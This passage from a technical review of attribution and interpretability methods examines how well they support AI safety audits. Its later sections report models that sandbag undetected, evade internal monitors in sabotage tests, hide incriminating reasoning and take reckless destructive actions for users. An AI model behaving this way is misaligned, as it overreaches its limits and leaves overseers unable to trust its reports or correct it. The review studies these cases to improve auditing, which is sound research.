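ABO also measures something different from a deletion test. It finds tokens that would raise the probability of $y$ if the model attended to them more, and these may not be the tokens the model used. In another experiment in the paper, a model overlooked the word "remaining" in a maths problem and answered 55% instead of 60%. Increasing its attention to that word corrected the answer. If the target were the correct answer, ABO could give "remaining" a high score because the model had overlooked it.

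### Following attribution through reasoning steps

Retrieving a password takes one step, but a model that writes out its reasoning uses the prompt to produce intermediate sentences and then uses those sentences to produce the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes a method called CAGE to trace the attribution back. It scores every earlier token for every generated token with some existing method, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting table of scores, the total influence along all paths is

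$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose an intermediate step depends only on prompt sentence 1, and the answer depends 70% on that step and 30% on prompt sentence 2. If we count only the direct links from the prompt to the answer, sentence 1 gets a score of 0, but CAGE gives it 0.7.

Dropping negative scores removes any record of text that made a step less likely. The rescaling also makes every step pass on a full unit of attribution, even a step that hardly depended on anything before it.

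The paper tests coverage on maths problems with unrelated sentences mixed in. A necessary sentence counts as covered if it receives between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, but with Integrated Gradients it did not improve coverage on the two 8-billion-parameter models (0.160 to 0.151 for Llama and 0.582 to 0.580 for Qwen).

This measure is seriously flawed because an explanation can achieve perfect coverage without distinguishing necessary sentences from unrelated ones. With three necessary sentences and two unrelated ones, for example, the accepted range is 0.167 to 0.5, so giving all five sentences 0.2 would achieve perfect coverage. CAGE combines scores from many steps, which may spread attribution more evenly, so some of its gain could come from that evenness alone.

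The deletion results are better evidence. In all 80 comparisons in the main results, removing the highest-ranked prompt sentences lowered the probability of the output faster when the ranking used CAGE. But the choice of underlying attribution method often mattered more. For Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions, adding CAGE to Integrated Gradients reduced the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) from 0.474 to 0.412. A method that replaces each sentence in turn and measures the effect scored 0.341 without CAGE, though it had an advantage because it replaces sentences with the same token as the test does.

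### Testing circuits

For internal components, the equivalent of keeping only the highlighted words is to keep only a circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide a benchmark that replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt. Let $m(C)$ be the difference between the two answers' logits with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(N)$ the difference for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ the difference with everything replaced. The circuit's faithfulness is

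$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

The benchmark measures $f$ for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections and summarizes the resulting curve with two scores. CPR, the area under the curve, is higher when circuits perform better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it measures how far the circuits are from matching the full model. If $f$ were 1.2 at every size because the circuits left out components that hurt performance, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2. The table gives CMD, for which zero is best.

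| Method | GPT-2, name-swap | Qwen-2.5, name-swap | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients from input to input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Integrated Gradients did best on average across the benchmark, but plain attribution patching beat it on some multiple-choice tasks. On Qwen, both beat exact patching by a wide margin, even though attribution patching only approximates it.

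Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching performed worse because it requires so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because it measures the effect of removing each connection alone, while the test removes many together. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exact patching scored 0.28 and attribution patching scored 0.73. Using too few examples would tend to move a score towards 0.5, so a score as low as 0.28 suggests there was also a systematic problem.

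A separate part of the benchmark tests whether features of an activation correspond to a concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on this test than the activation's ordinary coordinates.

### What activation patching measures

Studies of attribution patching report its error rates against activation patching, which they treat as ground truth. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this reference depends on the direction of the patch. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run measures the component's effect while everything else is corrupted, whereas patching a corrupted activation into a clean run measures its effect while everything else is clean. The difference between the two results is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

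The three functions to which Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions can illustrate the interaction if we treat their features as components. Each component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the patch changes only the first component.

| How the components combine | Clean value into corrupted run | Corrupted value into clean run | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
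| They add up: $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Both are necessary: $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either is enough: $\min(1,\ x_1+x_2)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

For a smooth model, the interaction is a second-order term,

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is an average of the Hessian over the states between the runs. It is small when the two prompts are similar or the later layers are nearly linear.

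Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both kinds of patch. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL, they correlated at 0.10. An attribution method could therefore reproduce the results of one kind of patch perfectly and still rank components very differently from the other kind.

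In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, head L9H9 had an effect of 2.575 when the rest of the run was corrupted and 0.294 when it was clean, and its rank fell from 1st to 12th. Four backup heads, which copy the right name much as the main heads do, fell from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th. Patching into the corrupted run, however, showed almost no effect for heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads matter only when other heads are using their output.

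Interactions also distort tests of whole circuits. Replacing the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced.

The effect measured in the corrupted run, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call "pure", can differ from the component's real importance. In the table, it is zero for a component that the output requires. They recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to remove it. This needs only one extra forward pass per component, because all components share the same clean and corrupted runs. But a single interaction score can't identify which other component is involved, so finding backups may still require patching groups of heads.

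Models with known circuits may make these tests too easy. Of 129 small programs compiled into transformers for another benchmark, 99 had practically no interactions. Success on such models is weak evidence that a method works when components depend on each other.

### Faithfulness relative to a set of interventions

These results make it hard to call an explanation faithful without saying which change it should predict. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, build this into their definition. An attribution is faithful relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions:

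- **Agreement:** the scores predict the measured effect of every intervention in the set to within $\xi$.
- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for the altered states that the interventions produce.

By this standard, gradients tend to fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is a larger change. Deletion tends to fail on validity. Madsen and colleagues argue that researchers can't reliably fix either problem after training and should design the model to support its explanations.

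Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked words, so masked text is normal input for it. A word's score is the change in the output logit when a mask replaces the word. The scores therefore match the effects of single masks by definition, and faithfulness is tested only when other interventions are included, such as masking several words together. If two words are redundant, masking either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, so both score zero. Masking both does change the logit, so the same explanation is faithful for single masks but unfaithful for pairs.

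This test also has limited validity, because the model learns during training to infer a masked word from its surroundings. It therefore treats a mask as a hidden word rather than as the absence of a word. A word that the model can predict from context will get a low score, even if the output depends on its meaning.

The strongest argument for explaining ordinary models after training is that people already use them. An explanation of Steerling-8B can't show why a different model gave a particular answer. Retraining also involves a performance trade-off. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That is a good result for an interpretable model, but it comes from the developer and covers only one full-scale model.

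Madsen and colleagues accept that explanations made after training can succeed, but object that nothing guarantees it. Researchers can partly make up for this by masking words or patching a random sample of components and measuring how well the results agree with the attribution scores. It is harder to check whether these interventions are valid tests. Activation patching at least inserts values that the model really produces on another prompt, although those values may never occur naturally in combination with the rest of the run. Fine-tuning an existing model on masked text is a compromise that gives weaker guarantees than training it that way from the start, and the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

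## What the scores can support in safety analysis

Safety researchers use attribution for several purposes, and the cost of a wrong score depends on the purpose.

| Use | Cost of a false lead | Cost of a missed cause | How to check the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding what drove a known bad output | A wasted experiment | A longer search | Change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes |
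| Concluding that a model has no dangerous tendency | A delayed release | The release of a dangerous model | No single experiment is enough |
| Raising alarms while a model runs | Reviewers' time and blocked users | A harmful output gets through | Count hits and false alarms on labelled examples |

Suppose a chatbot has told a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. An investigator can score the model's internal features, suppress the one with the highest score and generate the answer again. If the bad advice persists, the investigator tries the next feature. The attribution method only has to rank a real cause near the top, because the experiment rules out features that were ranked too high.

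### Why a short list can't show that a model is safe

An auditor who finds nothing alarming among the top scores can't conclude that the model is safe, because attribution explains only the outputs a model produces and can't reveal a tendency that none of the test prompts bring out. Suppose a harmful behaviour needs both a trigger phrase in the prompt and a particular component, so that $F = x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is the component's activation. On any prompt without the phrase, the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero, and so is the component's score. Activation patching also gives zero, because the component has no effect on that prompt. The score is therefore faithful, even though the model can still produce the harmful behaviour when the phrase is present.

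The problem remains even with the right prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when components back each other up, ranking them by their separate effects misses mechanisms that only a search through combinations would find. Such a search can be large, since a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million groups of three.

Random checks outside the list help, but they support only a weak conclusion. If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen features and none has a large effect, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all features have one. In a dictionary of 2 million features, almost 20,000 could still have large effects, and one might be enough to cause harm.

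### The impossibility theorems

Even with one prompt and one feature, a score can fail to answer a simple question about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study questions about small changes, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** as before, except that the baseline may be a collection of reference inputs, whose outputs are averaged.
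- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over different sets of the other features.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and decides between two descriptions of the model, such as "increasing" and "decreasing". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the description. The main theorem is that, for any complete and linear method,

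$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets exactly 1.

The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption when the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear.

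Three single-feature models illustrate the theorem. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the question is about the neighbourhood from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Model | Output between 0 and 0.9 | Output between 0.9 and 1.1 | Gradient at 1 | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Rises from 0 to 0.9 | $x$ | +1 | +1 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 1.1 | $2-x$ | −1 | +1 |
| C | Falls from 5 to 0.9 | $x$ | +1 | −4 |

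Models A and B have the same score, so no rule based on the score can distinguish the one that is increasing at the input from the one that is decreasing. Models A and C are identical throughout the neighbourhood, yet their scores have opposite signs. With only one feature, completeness makes the score equal the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, whatever the slope at the input. The same construction works with many features, because a model can ignore all but one of them, and linearity then gives that feature the same score as before.

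The scores in the table correctly give the effect of replacing the input with the baseline, which lowers the output by 1 in models A and B and raises it by 4 in model C. The theorem doesn't apply to the effect of erasing a feature, because that is a question about the baseline itself. But in a model with several interacting features, completeness doesn't guarantee that a feature's score gives the effect of erasing only that feature.

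### How far the theorems reach

The theorem describes the worst case, and training may never produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tried to show that failures are also common on average. They consider the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of $X^n$ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the score and the gradient have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models.

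That condition isn't sufficient. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline point of 0.8, the average of $X^2$ is 0.64, but the signs differ only when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.556, which happens about 2% of the time. The stated range is correct if the baseline values also average to zero. For example, with two equally likely baselines of about −0.77 and 0.77, the signs differ for 30% of the models. How often the scores mislead depends heavily on the baseline, even for such simple models.

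Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. They did not test any text models.

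They also prove that the gradient always identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. This guarantee is of little use for text, where real edits are never that small.

Another reply concerns curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study methods that are complete and linear, give a score of zero to features that never affect the output, and change only gradually when the model changes. They use a stronger form of linearity, which requires the scores for a sum of any two models to be the sums of their scores. For inputs between 0 and 1, they prove that every such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder no longer than

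$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $M$ is the largest curvature anywhere in the input space, and $L$ measures how strongly the scores react to a change in the model. If the model is linear, $M$ is zero and all these methods agree. Model B can mislead Integrated Gradients only because its output bends sharply at 0.9.

The bound is too loose to provide assurance about a language model. For a sentence with 15,360 embedding coordinates, the bound is $7{,}680\,LM$, so even with a curvature of $M = 0.01$, the remainder could be as large as about $77L$.

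Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they consider whether changing a feature by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five evaluations give a 92% chance of detecting this for one feature, but ten features together need roughly 20,000. In text, with a vocabulary of 50,000, a researcher can test every replacement for one token in at most 50,000 forward passes, but testing every replacement for a pair of tokens would take 2.5 billion.

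An audit also applies only to the weights that were examined. *The Attribution Impossibility* starts its proof from the fact that equally good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders. An auditor therefore can't assume that a ranking still holds after the model is retrained.

### Signals that nobody is looking for

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation on images. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class, so that the classifier learned to use it as a shortcut. They called a model defective if adding the signal to an ordinary image moved the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the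 time.

Saliency maps were compared on a similarity scale where values of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak and values above 0.75 are high. The table gives results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Defective and normal models on the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
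| Normal model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that someone who already suspects the tag can confirm the suspicion. The bottom row shows a risk of false alarms, because the normal model's maps also resembled a map of the tag, although that model didn't rely on the tag. All the methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

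Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle row that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal. But they also say that a high value in that row is a bad sign, and only guided backpropagation has one. The low values for the other two methods mean that the defective and normal models had visibly different maps. This doesn't show that the methods work, because two normal models trained from different seeds might differ as much, and the experiment needed that comparison to rule this out. An auditor also rarely has a normal model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for comparing different kinds of explanation when the signal is unknown, and concludes, more hopefully, that some may be effective.

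A study gives more direct evidence by asking 200 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the defective classifier, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made participants less confident in the classifier, but not enough to reject it. The median fell to 2 only among participants who received both a warning and an explanation based on named concepts.

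The words that Bastings and colleagues planted are the closest equivalent in text, but the researchers knew which words to look for. Some shortcuts in text have no location, like the blurred background. Suppose a classifier's margin is 0.1 times the number of tokens, minus 2. Every token then gets a score of 0.1, which is exactly right, but a reader who sees evenly shaded text has no reason to suspect that the classifier only measures length.

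### Tracing misaligned answers at OpenAI

OpenAI has used attribution to study bad outputs that were already known. Its researchers had earlier found sparse autoencoder features behind emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They chose candidate features by comparing feature activity before and after the training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features whose activity changes most may not cause the behaviour, and that the comparison requires two closely related models.

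Their replacement needs only one model. They took a model trained to give inaccurate health information and collected 35 prompts that it had answered both badly and acceptably. Let $a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$ in a middle layer, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on one answer. The feature's score at that token is

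$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Each score estimates, to first order, how much the loss would rise if the activation had only its average amount of the feature's direction. A positive score means the feature made the answer more likely. The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the acceptable answer's average from the bad answer's, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences. Since both answers follow the same prompt, the activations are the same and only the gradients differ. The subtraction therefore gives the attribution for the difference between the two losses, which is similar to using a margin as the target.

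Attribution takes one backward pass per answer, or 70 in total. Removing each feature separately and measuring the loss on every answer would take 140 million forward passes, because their autoencoders typically have 2 million features.

They then tested the 100 features by steering, suppressing each one in the misaligned model and amplifying it in a separate model without the problem, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the features changed the rate of misaligned answers in the expected direction, and the average effect was larger than for the 100 features whose activity changed most. A second study found similar results using 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

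The same feature ranked first in both studies. It responds to heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any feature they tested.

This is good evidence that the method finds features that can influence the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original 35 bad answers, because steering a different model towards extreme language only shows what the feature can do in that model. Suppressing the feature in the misaligned model is a better test of the cause. Setting the feature to its average value on the original prompts and measuring the loss on the original answers would test the estimate directly.

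The scores also have two limitations that steering the top 100 features can't reveal. They cover only the prompt, so a feature that becomes active while the model writes its answer gets no score. They also use each feature's direction without checking whether the autoencoder treats the feature as active, which can count the same effect more than once. For example, if $a-\bar a = (2, 0)$ and $g = (-3, 0)$, returning the whole activation to its average would raise the loss by 6 to first order, but the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 6 and 3.84, for a total of 9.84. This double counting does little harm when the aim is to find candidates, but it means that the scores are not shares of the total effect.

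Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the plain first-order estimate despite its known errors, which is reasonable when an experiment follows.

### Attribution in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has included similar methods in the system cards it publishes with new models. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. Attribution graphs come from circuit tracing, so an audit that uses them also leaves unexplained the parts of the computation that the replacement model fails to reproduce.

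The card for Claude Mythos Preview goes further, with a whole section on the model's internals that includes large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts and an analysis of overly aggressive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attributions to identify causally important features, with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

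Gradient attributions can suggest which of these features mattered, but showing that a feature caused a destructive action requires an intervention. A feature's name doesn't establish the direction of its effect. A feature that represents "this action is forbidden" could be active both when a model refuses to act and when it goes ahead, and could make the action less likely in both cases. The sign of the attribution gives a first estimate of the direction, which can be tested by suppressing the feature. Anthropic's card discusses a "dual role" for its "transgressive action" features, which is a good reason not to treat their activity as a simple measure of bad intent.

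The same caution applies to statements about what a model knows. In its card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. An active feature can show that the model contains this information, but Madsen and colleagues stress that information can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. Claiming that the model is aware therefore also requires evidence about what the feature does.

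### Alarms while a model runs

An alarm based on attribution scores can be useful even if the scores don't faithfully explain the model's output, as long as it separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Developers can measure how well it does this on labelled examples. But harmful cases are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

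A rule that works for directing further tests can be impractical as an alarm. Zhang and Wang's reliability flag, for example, was wrong about most of the estimates it flagged. Attribution scores are also awkward to compute on live traffic. They need a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, and someone has to choose the target function before knowing what the harm will be.

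A gradient-based detector could avoid part of this problem by scoring the prompt as a whole, without claiming that any particular word was responsible. It could compute the gradient of the loss on a standard compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is how", and compare it with the gradients from prompts already known to be harmful. The detector would still have to work on new kinds of attack, which known examples can't guarantee.

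Classifiers that read activations are simpler because the model already computes the activations. OpenAI reports in its account of the preparations for GPT-6 Astra that it added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Such a classifier outputs a single number with a gradient, so attribution could help a reviewer understand why it raised an alarm. The reviewer would still have to determine separately whether the alarm was correct.

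### Less readable reasoning

Developers have so far relied heavily on simpler evidence, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. On its page about emergent misalignment, OpenAI called this text useful for understanding current models but warned that it might not stay useful.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack reported that the model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

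The evidence has limits, since most of it comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and in its alignment tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But OpenAI says the results show the importance of auditing techniques that examine more than written reasoning.

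Astra's architecture may make this more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times and can therefore do more of their work before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

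Looping would also complicate attribution. One attention head would act several times on the same token, so a researcher would have to decide whether to score each pass separately or all passes together. The passes could interact, and each extra pass would put more nonlinear operations between an early activation and the output. Researchers may therefore have a greater need to score internal components in the same models where first-order estimates are least reliable.

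### A cheap screen or false assurance

Supporters of attribution in safety work can accept almost every criticism in this literature. Zhang and Wang describe the usual practice as a broad search using estimates that take little computation, followed by direct interventions on a short list. OpenAI's study followed this pattern. It began with known bad answers, used attribution to narrow 2 million candidates to 100, and then tested those with a different method. Even if half of the 100 had been irrelevant, the study would still have found many useful features with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to test everything.

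Critics worry that a chart of highlighted words or a graph of named features looks like an explanation even when the search finds nothing or nobody runs the interventions. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who saw the maps still didn't reject a defective classifier. Someone can also train a model to produce misleading gradients. An organisation under pressure to release a model could present a clean attribution audit as evidence of safety when the audit had little chance of finding a problem.

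Steerling-8B is Madsen and colleagues' alternative to explaining models after training. It passes its internal state through a layer of about 33,000 named concepts, and each logit is an exact sum of the contributions from that layer. An investigator can find the concept that contributed most to a bad output and suppress it without retraining. The exact sum removes estimation error between the layer and the logits, but it doesn't prove that a dangerous tendency is absent. The layer also has an unnamed part for everything the concepts don't cover, and a tendency that nobody named could pass through it.

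The screening argument is convincing for known failures, because interventions can expose screening mistakes. But the critics are right that a short list isn't evidence that a model is safe unless someone has measured how often the audit misses things. One way to measure this is to plant different harmful tendencies in copies of the model and give the copies to auditors who don't know what to look for. If the auditors find 12 of 20, a clean result on the real model is much weaker evidence of safety than it might appear. Finding all 20 would still only show that the audit can catch tendencies that resemble the planted ones.
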